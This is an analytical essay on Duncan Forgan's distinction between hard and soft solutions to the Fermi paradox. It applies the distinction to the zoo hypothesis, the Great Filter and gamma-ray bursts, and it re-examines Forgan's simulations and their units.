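# Forgan's hard and soft solutions to the Fermi paradox

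## What Forgan means by hard and soft solutions

Fermi's paradox is the conflict between the time that other civilizations have had to cross the Galaxy and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch, "Where is everybody?", although nobody knows exactly what he said or meant. The Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had already written about the problem in 1933. The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, gives the usual figures. A civilization that could travel between the stars, or send out machines that build copies of themselves on arrival, would need between one million and 100 million years to settle the Galaxy. The Earth is about 4.46 billion years old, more than forty times the longest of these estimates.

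Earth also formed later than most Earth-like planets in the Milky Way. Ćirković cites calculations by Charles Lineweaver that put their median age at about 6.4 billion years, which gives a typical one a head start of nearly two billion years. The astrophysicist Duncan Forgan, following an older argument by Frank Tipler, argues in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) that if a single civilization builds a single self-copying probe, the copies multiply exponentially and could reach every star in the galaxy in perhaps ten million years.

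In 1975 Michael Hart called the absence of extraterrestrials here "Fact A". Forgan uses the name more broadly, for the absence of any sign of extraterrestrials, including the failure of radio and optical searches to find one. *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, a 2016 paper, defends the same broad usage and treats Fermi's question as part of the general puzzle of why we detect no trace of anyone. The broad version is harder to explain. If interstellar travel were impossible, that would explain why we have no visitors, but not why nobody is transmitting.

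Forgan (2019) discusses sixty-six proposed solutions in his book *Solving Fermi's Paradox* and sorts them into three classes. According to Rare Earth solutions, habitable planets, life or intelligence seldom arise. In catastrophist solutions, civilizations arise but are destroyed before they make contact, by causes such as an asteroid, an exploding star, a war or (in one chapter) artificial intelligence. In most uncommunicative solutions, civilizations survive but we haven't noticed them, for reasons such as distance or a decision to keep quiet. The publisher's description calls this last class "non-empirical", which is a rather different idea.

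The distinction between hard and soft solutions cuts across these three classes. Forgan introduces it in section 3.3.4, on page 44. Two of the three classes also begin on that page, and the next part of the book begins on page 45, so he gives the distinction well under a page. The appendix, *A Database of Solutions to Fermi's Paradox*, groups its entries by the three classes and has no heading for hard or soft.

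The classes describe what happened to the aliens, and authors can disagree about where an idea belongs. Ćirković classes the proposal that Galaxy-wide disasters repeatedly set back the development of life as a catastrophe solution. Forgan classes it as an uncommunicative solution, in a chapter called "Intelligent Life Is New". The terms hard and soft instead describe how many separate things have to turn out the same way for us to hear nothing. Forgan had used the two terms for years before the book came out, and the idea behind them is even older.

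### Where the distinction comes from

Hart had already seen the difficulty in 1975, when he objected to explanations that rest on how aliens behave, for instance that they don't care to travel or that they destroy themselves. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) revives his argument and calls it his most underappreciated one. Hart granted that such a reason might explain why the inhabitants of "Vega III" chose not to visit the Earth in 600,000 BC. But the reason has to hold for every species in the Galaxy throughout its history, and "civilizations and cultures change". The 2014 paper uses the term "monocultural fallacy" for the mistake of applying a reason that could be true of one culture to all of them. Hart's argument covers epochs as well as species, so a civilization that stays at home for a million years and then starts to travel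 is also an exception.

David Brin's *The Great Silence* (1983) applied a similar requirement, which he called non-exclusivity, to every proposed answer. A lecturer's summary, also titled *The 'Great Silence'*, describes it as the idea that "diversity will prevail unless some mechanism exists to enforce conformity". Of the available hypotheses, Brin kept only two that fit both the observations and this requirement. He called both "depressing to consider" in his conclusion, which Science Frontiers reprinted in *The 'great silence'* (1984).

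One of the two was "Deadly Probes", in which self-copying machines hunt down young civilizations. The other was "Ecological Holocaust", in which an early wave of settlers strips a large region of its resources and leaves a wasteland. The probes pass because the explanation doesn't require most species to be alike. In the lecturer's version, one species in 10,000 might be paranoid enough to build them, and its machines would then silence the rest.

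The terms "hard" and "soft" appear in Ćirković's 2009 review. He lists five background assumptions that turn the age of the Galaxy and the lack of aliens into a paradox, and one of them is non-exclusivity. Without it, the paradox would be easy to solve, because each missing civilization could be missing for a different reason. He notes that some of the literature uses "hardness" instead, and he treats the two terms as equivalent. A hard (non-exclusive) solution relies on a small number of independent causes, while a soft (exclusive) solution needs many local causes that all happen to produce the same result.

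As the lecturer reports it, Brin's requirement is a claim about the universe, that civilizations will vary unless something stops them, while Ćirković's is a rule for choosing between hypotheses. If Brin is right, soft solutions are improbable, whereas Ćirković's rule alone makes them only less economical, which is a weaker objection. Brin's claim is stronger, but the evidence for variety among civilizations comes from one planet. Forgan appeals to that evidence himself when he writes that humanity repeatedly refutes the assumption that a civilization is unified in purpose. That seems a fair point about humans. We can only guess how far it applies to other civilizations, though variety is probably a better guess than uniformity.

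Forgan adopted the terms two years after Ćirković's review. In *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011), he credits Ćirković for the definitions and calls the zoo hypothesis, on which aliens have agreed to leave the Earth alone, a soft solution because a single civilization could break the agreement. In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016), he says more specifically that a solution is soft because it needs "uniformity of motive", meaning that all the civilizations able to contact us share the same reason not to. He also treats softness as a matter of degree, since changes in the relations between civilizations could make the zoo hypothesis harder or softer.

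### Covering everyone and counting causes

This history mixes two ideas. The first is coverage. A solution is hard if it accounts for every civilization and soft if it leaves some out. The second is the number of independent causes. People confuse the two because good hard solutions do well on both, but Ćirković's own example shows how they differ.

If one old civilization destroyed itself in a nuclear war, that would explain almost nothing, because all the others would still be unaccounted for. If every civilization destroyed itself soon after inventing nuclear weapons, none would be left to detect. On the coverage reading, this second hypothesis is as hard as a solution can be. Ćirković nevertheless calls it soft, because it requires a separate war on every planet, each arising from that planet's own politics. It assumes full coverage without explaining why so many unconnected histories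 should end the same way.

The wars do have a cause in common, since nuclear physics is the same everywhere and puts the same bomb within reach of every technological species. But this gives each species only the means, and Ćirković would argue that social and political developments on different planets are very unlikely to be correlated. Later in the review he ranks catastrophes by how correlated they would be. Uncorrelated ones, such as self-destruction or a slide into permanent totalitarianism, rank low on his scale, while correlated ones, such as deadly probes, rank much higher. Correlation is a clearer test than the number of causes, since many causes can be described as one, such as "aggression". It doesn't settle every case, because Ćirković admits that for some ideas, such as civilizations transforming themselves into something we couldn't recognize, nobody can say how tightly correlated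 the events would be.

The two readings also differ when a solution has few causes but poor coverage. Forgan considers outbursts from the black hole at the center of the Galaxy. A single outburst could affect life on planets across roughly ten thousand light years, but the Milky Way is much larger than that. Forgan judges that even a small handful of biospheres that did not fit the pattern would make this type of solution untenable.

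So a hard solution has to cover every civilization through one cause or a few shared ones. A soft solution covers them all only if many civilizations separately act, or end, in the same way. Forgan's remark about the single treaty-breaker fits this definition. If the causes are independent, each civilization is another chance for an exception, and one exception may be enough to end the silence. The lecturer, summarizing Brin, makes the same point about self-destruction: even if only one species in a hundred survived its crisis, the survivors should still come to dominate the Galaxy.

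The 2016 wording, uniformity of motive, describes only the soft solutions in which aliens choose to be silent. The nuclear explanation is also soft, even though civilizations that destroy themselves in nuclear war share no motive concerning us. Treating the 2016 wording as the full definition would therefore exclude most of the soft catastrophes.

*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) describes a galaxy by eight parameters and counts any combination of values as a solution if it keeps the chance of contact at or below five percent. The solutions form a continuum with no pronounced clusters, though they lean toward galaxies in which advanced civilizations are short-lived. Forgan's distinction adds information about why they are short-lived. The average lifetime would be the same if one disaster had ended all the civilizations (a hard solution) or if each had died out in its own way (a soft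 one).

### Why prefer a hard solution, and what the preference is worth

Ćirković argues for hard solutions from causal parsimony, the preference for explanations that use fewer causes. Each independent cause is another event that must happen for the explanation to hold. The nuclear explanation requires a separate war on every planet in the population, and one war doesn't make the others more likely. A shared cause, such as a gamma-ray burst that sterilizes much of the Galaxy, accounts for many silences with one event. He says we should favor hard solutions "as long as we have any choice".

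Ćirković concludes that nobody has yet found a clearly non-exclusive solution that also meets his other requirements, which include taking our observations at face value and not treating the Earth as special. Brin was more optimistic and thought he had two candidates. Ćirković credits Ecological Holocaust, for example, with being non-exclusive, but points out that it doesn't explain what became of the settlers or why we see no remains of their engineering. If they died out, the hypothesis needs a further explanation and begins to lose the simplicity that made it attractive.

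A shared cause can also be too weak to explain the Fermi paradox. In his probe paper, Forgan tests the idea that self-copying probes mutate, that some mutants prey on the others, and that these predators reduce the population until we no longer see it. By Ćirković's standard this should score fairly well, since one mutated lineage could spread from star to star. Forgan modeled 500 stars as a network, with predators and prey multiplying at each star and traveling to its neighbors. Large numbers of ordinary probes survived, too many for the idea to explain why we see none. He rejected it because of how the populations behaved, which counting causes would not have revealed.

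Parsimony ranks explanations but doesn't show that any of them is true. Using it here also assumes that there are silent civilizations to explain. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) describes the paradox as a conflict between the apparently lifeless universe we observe and a prior expectation that intelligent life elsewhere is very probable. If that expectation is wrong, there may be no silent civilizations, and so no need to choose between a hard and a soft explanation of their silence.

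Forgan is not entirely consistent about how softness relates to validity. The abstract of his 2016 paper refers to the zoo solution's "softness, or general validity", as if the two were the same. His 2011 paper more carefully concludes that the zoo hypothesis is soft and therefore unsatisfactory, but that his results cannot invalidate it. The earlier wording is better, because a soft explanation could be true by luck, or because its supposedly independent causes share something nobody has identified. Biology has examples of such a shared factor. Brin's article, in the lecturer's summary, points to dolphins, tuna and the extinct ichthyosaurs, which evolved similar shapes in distant lineages. Water resists all swimmers in the same way. If some comparable pressure acts on every technological society, an explanation that now looks soft is in fact harder, and whoever proposes it has to say what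 the pressure is.

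## How to test a solution: the zoo hypothesis

Forgan never set out a procedure for deciding whether a solution is hard or soft. But the same few questions come up in his papers on the zoo hypothesis and in the older work by Hart, Brin and Ćirković. They fit into a test of five steps:

1. Say what must be true of each civilization, at every stage of its history, as Hart required.
2. Count the independent causes, which is Ćirković's criterion.
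3. Ask what one exception would do, as Forgan did with the treaty-breaker.
4. Ask what could make civilizations alike, since Brin expected them to differ unless something enforced conformity.
5. Ask what evidence would harden or soften the claim.

The first three steps mostly require careful reading of the hypothesis. The fourth and fifth require research, some of which Forgan did for the zoo hypothesis using simulations.

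### What the zoo requires

The radio astronomer John Ball proposed the idea in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973). He suggested that intelligent life may be "almost ubiquitous" and that it doesn't interact with us because it has set us aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo. Ball predicted that "we shall never find them because they do not want to be found" (quoted in Nielsen, *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, 2015). Proposed motives include protecting a primitive species from harmful contact and preserving an interesting one for alien anthropologists.

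Ball's later essay *Extraterrestrial Intelligence: Where Is Everybody?* distinguishes the zoo hypothesis from a humbler possibility, that aliens know about us and don't care. He thought this likely but unpopular. Forgan's 2011 definition covers both, but indifferent aliens don't need a treaty to leave us alone. They also have no reason to hide, so indifference explains why nobody contacts us but not why we can't see their engineering.

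The zoo hypothesis requires each civilization, for as long as it lasts, to keep its ships and signals away from us and to conceal anything else we might notice. This requirement can apply to many more civilizations than exist today. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, illustrates this with the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate of star formation by a series of fractions and by the average lifetime of a civilization. He deliberately sets everything except the lifetime to one, so that a new civilization appears every year. If each lasts 1,000 years, only about 1,000 exist now, but some ten billion have existed over the history of the Galaxy. Any of them might have settled the Earth before we evolved, but Crawford points out that none did, because our evolutionary history is intact.

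The number of causes depends on the version of the zoo hypothesis. If every civilization independently decides to leave us alone, there are as many causes as civilizations. A treaty doesn't reduce these to a single cause, because each signatory still needs its own reason to sign and keep complying. Only a zoo that one power imposes on all the others comes close to having one cause.

One civilization that broke the rule against contact would be enough to end the zoo, since a single message or spacecraft could reveal the others. Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024) quotes the astrobiologists Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch on why such exceptions are likely. We know nothing about alien sociology, they write, but the tendency to colonize, for instance, must follow some probability distribution. The more civilizations there have been, the more of them will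 lie at the expansionist end of that distribution, and we don't see any of those.

So far the zoo looks soft, unless something makes civilizations alike.

### Could the first civilization set the rules?

Hair (2011), in *Temporal Dispersion of the Emergence of Intelligence*, proposed a way to get the uniformity of motive that the zoo hypothesis requires. All later civilizations might follow the lead of the first, which would be present as they developed and could bring them up in its own customs. Hair simulated when civilizations emerge and examined the gap between the first and the second. If arrival times follow a bell curve, the earliest arrivals lie far out in its tail and tend to be far apart. According to Forgan's account of the model, the first civilization might have had the Galaxy to itself for up to 300 million years.

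Forgan replied that a head start is useful only if the influence arrives in time, and influence can't travel faster than light. A civilization that develops before it hears from its elders will already have customs of its own. He therefore compared the gap in time between each civilization and the next with the distance between them:

H = c²(time gap)² − distance²

Here c is the speed of light, and a civilization "arrives" when it builds its first radio telescope or something equivalent. The older civilization's signal can reach the younger one before the younger one arrives if H is positive, but not if H is negative.

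Suppose two civilizations are 10 kiloparsecs apart, or 32,600 light years. Measured in years and light years, c is 1. With a gap of 20,000 years, H is 20,000² − 32,600², or about −660 million, and the signal arrives 12,600 years too late. With a gap of 100,000 years, H is about +8.9 billion, and the younger species grows up with a signal that began arriving 67,400 years before it could build a receiver. (Forgan gives the length of this lead as √H/c, which comes to about 94,500 years here. That is too long, because the lead is simply the gap minus the travel time. The sign of H is still right, and his argument depends on the sign.)

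Forgan applied the formula in two models. The first was a toy model with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 civilizations, scattered at random over a flat ring between 7 and 9 kiloparsecs from the center of the Galaxy. He drew their arrival times from a bell curve, independently of their locations. He ran each of five parameter settings 10,000 times, compared with Hair's 100 runs. The longest head start for the first civilization grew to about two billion years. But H kept switching between positive and negative from one civilization to the next, with an average close to zero, so the "chain of culture" broke repeatedly.

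The second model used 30 simulated galaxies with realistic star formation and chemistry, which makes time and place weakly correlated. Forgan analyzed a sparse "Rare Earth" version and a more crowded baseline. In the sparse version, the chain broke at least once in each of the 30 galaxies. In the baseline, H was below zero for most of the galaxy's history. He concluded that no single culture would span the whole Galaxy, though several regional ones might form.

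### A problem with the units

The numbers in the 2011 paper are inconsistent. Forgan measures distance in kiloparsecs and time in millions of years. He says that H is about 2,000 early in the sparse simulations, and that this means a civilization can signal the next one for about 50 million years before it arrives. The square root of 2,000 is 44.7 kiloparsecs, which light would cross in roughly 50 million years only if it traveled about one kiloparsec per million years. Light actually travels a million light years in that time, or about 307 kiloparsecs.

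At the true speed, an H of 2,000 corresponds to 146,000 years (44.7 ÷ 307 = 0.146 million). To get the 50 million years that Forgan reports, H would have to be (307 × 50)², or about 236 million.

He may have made the slip only when he described the results. The printed values suggest that it may also have affected the simulations, though they can't prove it. Gaps between civilizations in the sparse galaxies reached about 300 million years. At the true speed of light, a gap that long gives an H of about 8.5 billion, wherever the two civilizations are.

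If the simulations did use the slow value, this matters a good deal for the conclusion. The toy ring is 18 kiloparsecs across, and light crosses that in 59,000 years. Any gap longer than 59,000 years therefore leaves the chain intact, and the toy model spreads its arrivals over billions of years. A rough calculation from Forgan's own inputs gives the number of breaks to expect. For N arrival times on a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the number of neighboring pairs less than a time t apart is roughly N²t/(2σ√π). Take σ as 1,500 million years, as in three of his five settings, and t as 33,000 years, the time light needs for the average distance between two points in the ring. The expected number of broken links is then:

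| Civilizations | Expected broken links per run |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | about 600 |

The chain still breaks in a crowded galaxy, though far less often than Forgan's plots suggest. With 100 civilizations, it would hold in about 94 percent of runs, the opposite of what he reports. Somebody would have to rerun the 30 realistic galaxies to find out how many of their breaks remain.

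The chain is also a demanding standard, because Forgan has each civilization pass its culture only to the next in line. Two that arise close together in time but far apart in space therefore count as a break, even if an older neighbor is already talking to both. He acknowledges that one very long-lived civilization could repair the breaks, but thinks this makes the zoo hypothesis an even softer solution, because we know nothing about how long civilizations last. At the true speed of light, the repair is easier than he suggests. A first civilization with a head start of 300 million years needs only some tens of thousands of years to reach anyone in the ring, so it mainly needs to survive and keep the same goal throughout.

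This weakens the claim that the speed of light by itself rules out a common culture, but it doesn't make the zoo hypothesis a hard solution. A positive H means that a young civilization could have heard the rules, but it might still reject them. Hart's objection that cultures change also applies to the founder, which would have to hold the same policy for hundreds of millions of years.

The speed of light is a more serious obstacle to enforcement. News of a violation on the far side of the Galaxy could take tens of thousands of years to reach the authorities, and their reply would take just as long. Sending police would be much slower. Forgan puts humanity's speed record at about a hundred-thousandth of the speed of light, and at that speed a trip of 10 kiloparsecs takes more than three billion years. Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, cite Forgan's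 later work when they call a single galaxy-wide culture "highly contrived", given the finite speed of causality. They are talking about maintaining such a culture, and the argument is stronger against that than against founding one.

### A galactic club or several cliques

Forgan returned to the question in 2016 with a method that no longer depended on an unbroken chain. He placed civilizations in a ring 6 to 10 kiloparsecs from the galactic center and gave each an arrival time and a lifetime. A program then sorted them by arrival. The first civilization led a group, and every later civilization that it could reach while both could still communicate joined that group. The earliest civilization left over then led a new group, and the program repeated this step until every civilization belonged to a group. He ran each combination of settings 30 times and averaged the results. He called a single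 group a "Galactic Club", which could in principle agree on a zoo, and multiple groups "Galactic Cliques".

The number of groups depended heavily on how close together the civilizations arrived. With an average lifetime of 100,000 years and a standard deviation in arrival times of 100 million years, nearly every civilization formed its own group until there were more than 300 of them. With a standard deviation of one million years, the count settled at about three groups once there were more than 1,000 civilizations. The uncertainty was about one group, so a single club was barely possible. When lifetimes are short, a long gap between arrivals mostly means that the first civilization dies out before the others appear. This reverses the reasoning of Hair, who wanted arrivals spread out to give the first civilization a long head start.

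Forgan then fixed the number of civilizations at 500 and varied how long they last. The results section gives the average lifetime required for a single club as more than about 250,000 years, but the abstract gives several million years and the conclusion gives much longer than one million. The longer figures fit the method better because, even with the narrowest spread, the 500 arrivals are spaced over about six million years, and a leader that lasts 250,000 years can't meet most of them.

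A club therefore needs civilizations that nearly all last for millions of years and nearly all emerge within a few million years of each other, in a galaxy that is billions of years old. Forgan considers this unlikely unless something resets the biological clocks on many planets at once. Gamma-ray bursts are a proposed candidate, but they sterilize planets only within a few kiloparsecs. He adds that a single ancient, long-lived civilization would not unite the Galaxy either. That claim is harder to accept, because light crosses his whole ring in about 65,000 years, so a long-lived civilization that arose first could reach almost everyone who came later.

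He also concedes that his model covers only the starting conditions. Cliques that begin separately can later meet and may reach agreement through politics, even without a shared upbringing. A dominant clique might impose an authoritarian monoculture. Agreement can also break down when a clique that once respected a treaty takes in new members and drops it. Forgan concludes that if the zoo exists and rests on a galactic monoculture, somebody most likely imposed that monoculture, perhaps against the wishes of others. This answers the fourth step better than Hair does, because a power that wants the Earth left alone has a motive to stop everyone else from visiting, which a civilization that merely prefers to stay at home lacks.

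An imposed zoo would be a harder solution in Forgan's sense, but it would also be more difficult to hide. The science fiction writer James Cambias, quoted in Centauri Dreams, argues that keepers able to operate across interstellar distances must give off heat, radio waves and laser light. They also have to tell other travelers where the boundary is, and doing so by firing on intruders would be conspicuous. Cambias thinks the inhabitants of a zoo would inevitably detect the keepers. That seems too strong when we know so little about what such keepers could conceal, but he is right that enforcement gives them more to hide.

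### "The zoo hypothesis or nothing"

A soft solution may still be the best one available. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024), in *Is the Apparent Absence of Extraterrestrial Technological Civilizations Down to the Zoo…*, review the proposed answers and conclude that either technological civilizations are extremely rare or absent in the Galaxy, or they are deliberately hiding from us.

They reach this conclusion by eliminating rival solutions, and one of their reasons for doing so is very close to the first step of the test. Schulze-Makuch, writing for Big Think, says that aliens destroying themselves or staying at home would resolve the paradox only if every civilization in the Milky Way did so, which he finds unlikely. The zoo hypothesis is also about behavior, so it faces the same difficulty. Both authors recognize this. In a passage that Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?*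 (2024) reproduces, they say that independently evolved civilizations would all have to accept the same rules, possibly for billions of years. They quote Olaf Stapledon's 1937 novel *Star Maker*, in which different races "were apt to have different policies for the galaxy".

They consider two ways out. One is Ronald Bracewell's older idea of a "pre-emptive civilization", which sets the rules for everybody who comes later and so resembles Hair's first civilization. The other is the astrophysicist Amri Wandel's suggestion that aliens may be interested only in technological societies. They would then need to avoid us for a few thousand years at most, and perhaps only a few hundred, which would make an agreement to do so easier to keep. But Wandel's version needs a separate explanation for why nobody settled here during the billions of years when the Earth had life but no technology. Schulze-Makuch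 is not convinced that aliens would pass over such planets, since we would be excited to visit any planet with life on it.

Schulze-Makuch leans toward the zoo hypothesis and Crawford toward civilizations being rare, and they have bet a bottle of whiskey on whether convincing evidence of alien technology turns up within 15 years. In his 2026 paper, Crawford says he sees no reason why many civilizations would follow the same rules. He calls the assumption that they would an instance of the "monocultural fallacy", a term that Jason Wright and colleagues used in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*. He infers that the zoo hypothesis can't be right if civilizations are common, and that optimistic versions of the Drake equation are probably wrong.

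A defender of the zoo hypothesis could reply that there are only a handful of civilizations, and a handful might well agree. Wright and colleagues anticipated this reply for behavioral explanations in general, and said that it amounts to conceding that intelligent life is rare. It also gives up Ball's starting point, that intelligence may be almost everywhere. A zoo run by three civilizations is possible, but whatever keeps the number that low would then explain most of the paradox.

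Crawford's objection is stronger against a voluntary zoo than against an imposed one, where most civilizations obey because they have no choice. He doesn't discuss the imposed version at any length, and nobody has shown that it is impossible. It has the advantage of needing only one cause, but the requirements are very demanding. An early power would have to last for an extraordinarily long time, never change its mind about us and never miss an intruder.

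Ball's prediction that we shall never find the keepers seems to make the hypothesis untestable. Crawford describes a possible way around this, based on earlier proposals by Alexey Arkhipov. Any civilization that works in space produces debris, and starlight pushes the smallest specks out of its planetary system. Some would drift into ours over billions of years, and a quarantine might be unable to stop particles a thousandth of a millimeter across. Searchers could look for fragments of unusual alloys in the soil of the Moon. Finding many would count against "nothing", because it would mean that spacefaring civilizations had been common. It would also make a voluntary zoo softer, since more civilizations would have to keep the rules. The zoo might then be the best remaining explanation, even though it would be less plausible than before.

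Crawford also suggests surveying planets around other stars. If rich biospheres are common but signs of technology are absent, civilizations may be hiding. But he notes that the same result would follow if complex life hardly ever develops technology. In that case there is a Great Filter, Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes it so improbable that dead matter will give rise to a visible, expanding civilization. Crawford thinks it may eventually take interstellar probes to tell the two explanations apart.

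## Applying the test to the Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the Great Filter in his essay *The Great Filter* (1998). He starts from the fact that nothing we can see in space looks settled or rebuilt. He then lists nine steps that lead from dead matter to a civilization we would notice: the right kind of star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, the stage we are at now, and a "colonization explosion". The visible universe contains about a billion trillion stars, and apparently nothing around any of them has completed all nine steps. At least one step must therefore be much less likely than it looks. Forgan's book introduces the idea in section 1.3.

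An early filter lies before our stage. Life might hardly ever begin, or might hardly ever produce intelligence. A late filter lies after our stage, in which case civilizations like ours are common but almost all fail to spread. Hanson leans toward an early filter. He counts roughly nine hard biological steps, and adds the chance of a suitable planet and the chance of surviving our present stage. If each of these eleven cuts the odds by a factor of 100 on average, together they cut them by a factor of 10²², which is enough to explain why no star has produced a civilization that spread.

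The test applies to proposed causes of the Great Filter. The filter itself is neither hard nor soft, because it is the quantity those causes are meant to explain. Hanson made a similar demand of social explanations, such as the claim that advanced species lose their taste for material growth. He wrote that these outcomes would have to follow from situations like ours "with a very high reliability".

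### How reliable a filter has to be

Suppose that N civilizations have reached our stage and that some cause stops each of them, independently, with probability p (the capture probability). The chance that none escapes is p multiplied by itself N times, or p^N:

| Civilizations (N) | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.997 | 0.99997 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
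| 100,000 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 0.37 |

With 1,000 civilizations and a p of 0.99, we would expect ten to escape, and the chance that none does is about 0.00004. For a 99 percent chance that none escapes, p must be about 0.99999. Sandberg and colleagues likewise write that if only 99 percent of other civilizations annihilated themselves, this "would do little to resolve the paradox".

When there are few civilizations, a soft solution can work without p being very close to 1. With three civilizations and a p of 0.9, the chance that all three are silent is 0.73. Softness is therefore a serious objection only if there are many civilizations whose silence needs explaining.

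If a common cause that stops all the civilizations at once operates with probability r, the chance of silence becomes r + (1 − r)p^N. With 1,000 civilizations and a p of 0.99, a one-in-ten chance of a common cause raises the chance of silence from 0.00004 to about 0.1. Without the common cause, p would have to rise to about 0.998 to give the same result. Adding more civilizations shrinks the second term but does not change r, provided that the cause reaches all of them.

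In practice nobody knows p. If it is the same for every civilization and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, averaging p^N over that range gives 1/(N + 1), or about 0.001 for 1,000 civilizations. Nearly all of that 0.001 comes from the possibility that p is above 0.995. If each civilization instead had its own p, drawn independently from the same range, the chance would be (1/2)^N, or roughly 10⁻³⁰¹. Shared uncertainty acts like a common cause because the same unknown p affects every civilization's outcome.

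The result also depends on what kind of uncertainty we have. If instead we don't know even the order of magnitude of the escape rate, and it is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to one, the chance of silence among 1,000 civilizations is about 46 percent. An explanation with a shared p is thus harder than one in which p varies from planet to planet, but its proponents still have to explain why p should be so close to 1.

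### War, ecological collapse and a ceiling on technology

Nuclear war is the standard example of a soft solution, and Hanson's treatment of it shows how much the result depends on N. He thinks it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage avoids a devastating war or ecological disaster. That rate would be enough for 1,000 civilizations in our Galaxy, since the probability that none of them avoids disaster is 0.999999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.999. Hanson says it would still leave most of the Great Filter unexplained, because he has to account for the whole visible universe. One in a million supplies only six of the roughly 21 factors of ten he needs.

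The capture probability for war is also lower than the chance that a civilization has a war, because not every war would end its chances of expanding into space. Hanson points out that the war would probably have to come before the species spread across its own solar system, and that a social collapse would have to leave nothing that could try again. If a planet gets ten independent attempts and each has a 90 percent chance of failing, the chance that they all fail is about 35 percent.

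The case for a shared cause is slightly stronger for ecological collapse. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (Corbet, 2025) cites proposals that sustainability and waste heat limit how far any civilization can grow, and thermodynamics is the same everywhere. But a civilization that sees the limit coming can slow its growth or move its industry off the planet. Because civilizations can respond differently to the same physical limit, this solution is still soft.

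Corbet's own proposal, "mundanity", is that technology levels off everywhere at a stage not enormously beyond ours, so nobody builds Dyson spheres (swarms or shells of collectors that capture a star's light) or runs a powerful beacon for millions of years. This is a hard solution if the laws of physics set the ceiling, because it then applies to every civilization whatever its biology or politics. The evidence for a ceiling is rather thin. Corbet mentions a slowdown in Moore's law and the decline in American energy use per person since 1979, but both come from one civilization over a few decades.

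The ceiling doesn't rule out slow self-copying probes, so something else has to stop them. Corbet concedes that this may be the weakest part of his argument. He suggests that civilizations become bored after meeting perhaps 100 others at the same level, and then decide that exploring further isn't worth the risk of the probes turning dangerous. With his figure of 100,000 civilizations, each would explore about 0.1 percent of the Galaxy.

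That doesn't keep the probes away from us. If all 100,000 civilizations explored 0.1 percent of the Galaxy each, they would cover it a hundred times over. Even if only one in a hundred did, their territories would add up to the whole Galaxy. Corbet can avoid this problem if nearly all civilizations stay at home, perhaps because they have already picked up their neighbors' stray radio signals. Mundanity is a hard explanation for the missing megastructures, but it is a soft one for the missing probes because p has to be about 0.9999999 for 99 percent confidence that none of 100,000 civilizations sends probes our way.

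### Gamma-ray bursts and the phase transition

Ćirković's example of a hard cause was a gamma-ray burst, a brief, enormously powerful flash from a collapsing star or a collision between neutron stars. The idea that bursts explain the silence goes back to 1999, when Annis published *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence*. He estimated that a typical galaxy has averaged one burst every three million years, but that bursts have become rarer and now occur about every 220 million years. He also argued that land animals need about 200 million years to evolve intelligence. Earlier bursts would therefore have reset evolution before intelligence appeared, but the gaps are now long enough that it should be appearing all over the Galaxy.

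Annis compared this to a phase transition, such as water turning to ice when the temperature falls below a threshold. The bursts are an early filter, because he doubted that they would kill an advanced civilization. He explicitly assumed that each burst is lethal to land life throughout the Galaxy.

In *On The Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology*, Vukotić and Ćirković (2007) replaced this assumption with a probability, Q, that a burst resets a given planet. In simulations with Q at 0.5 and 0.99, the histories of different planets became correlated, most visibly at 0.99. In *Astrobiological Phase Transition*, Ćirković and Vukotić (2008) then modeled a billion stars and found that a high Q leaves practically no inhabited planets much older than the Earth. They describe an astrophysical explanation as "necessarily 'hard'".

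The gamma-ray burst filter isn't necessarily a hard solution. Whether it is depends on Q, the fraction of habitable planets that each burst hits. At Annis's rates, the Galaxy has had about five bursts in the last billion years. If Q is 0.5 and the bursts strike independently, about 3 percent of planets escape all five. Among a billion habitable planets, that leaves about 30 million with a billion uninterrupted years for life to evolve. If Q is 0.99, the expected number of such planets is 0.1.

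Q depends partly on how far away a burst can kill. Vukotić and Ćirković relied on an estimate of 14 kiloparsecs. Forgan allowed only a few kiloparsecs in 2016, and noted that even this was disputed. The habitable ring in his model is 20 kiloparsecs across, so a single burst with that range would miss most of it. *Are Local Group Dwarf Spheroidal Galaxies the First Safe Planet-hosting Environments?* (2025) uses a still shorter lethal distance of one kiloparsec, and a beam ten degrees wide. One such burst would sterilize at most about one part in 18,000 of the Galaxy's disk, using Corbet's dimensions for the disk.

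Some evidence suggests that gamma-ray bursts have a longer reach. Finke and Razzaque (2024) calculated in *Is Gamma-ray Burst 221009A Really a Once-in-10,000 Year Event?* that a burst similar to this one, the brightest on record, could cause a mass extinction from 32 kiloparsecs away. They propose that it belongs to a separate population of bursts with very narrow jets, which would strike any given planet in the Galaxy about once every 500 million years. Confirming this would probably take more than a century of observation.

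Even if they are right, these bursts wouldn't synchronize planets across the Galaxy. Jets with an opening angle of 0.8 degrees cover only about a ten-thousandth of the sky, so different bursts hit different planets at different times. If each planet were hit on average once every 500 million years, about 14 percent of them would go a billion years without a hit.

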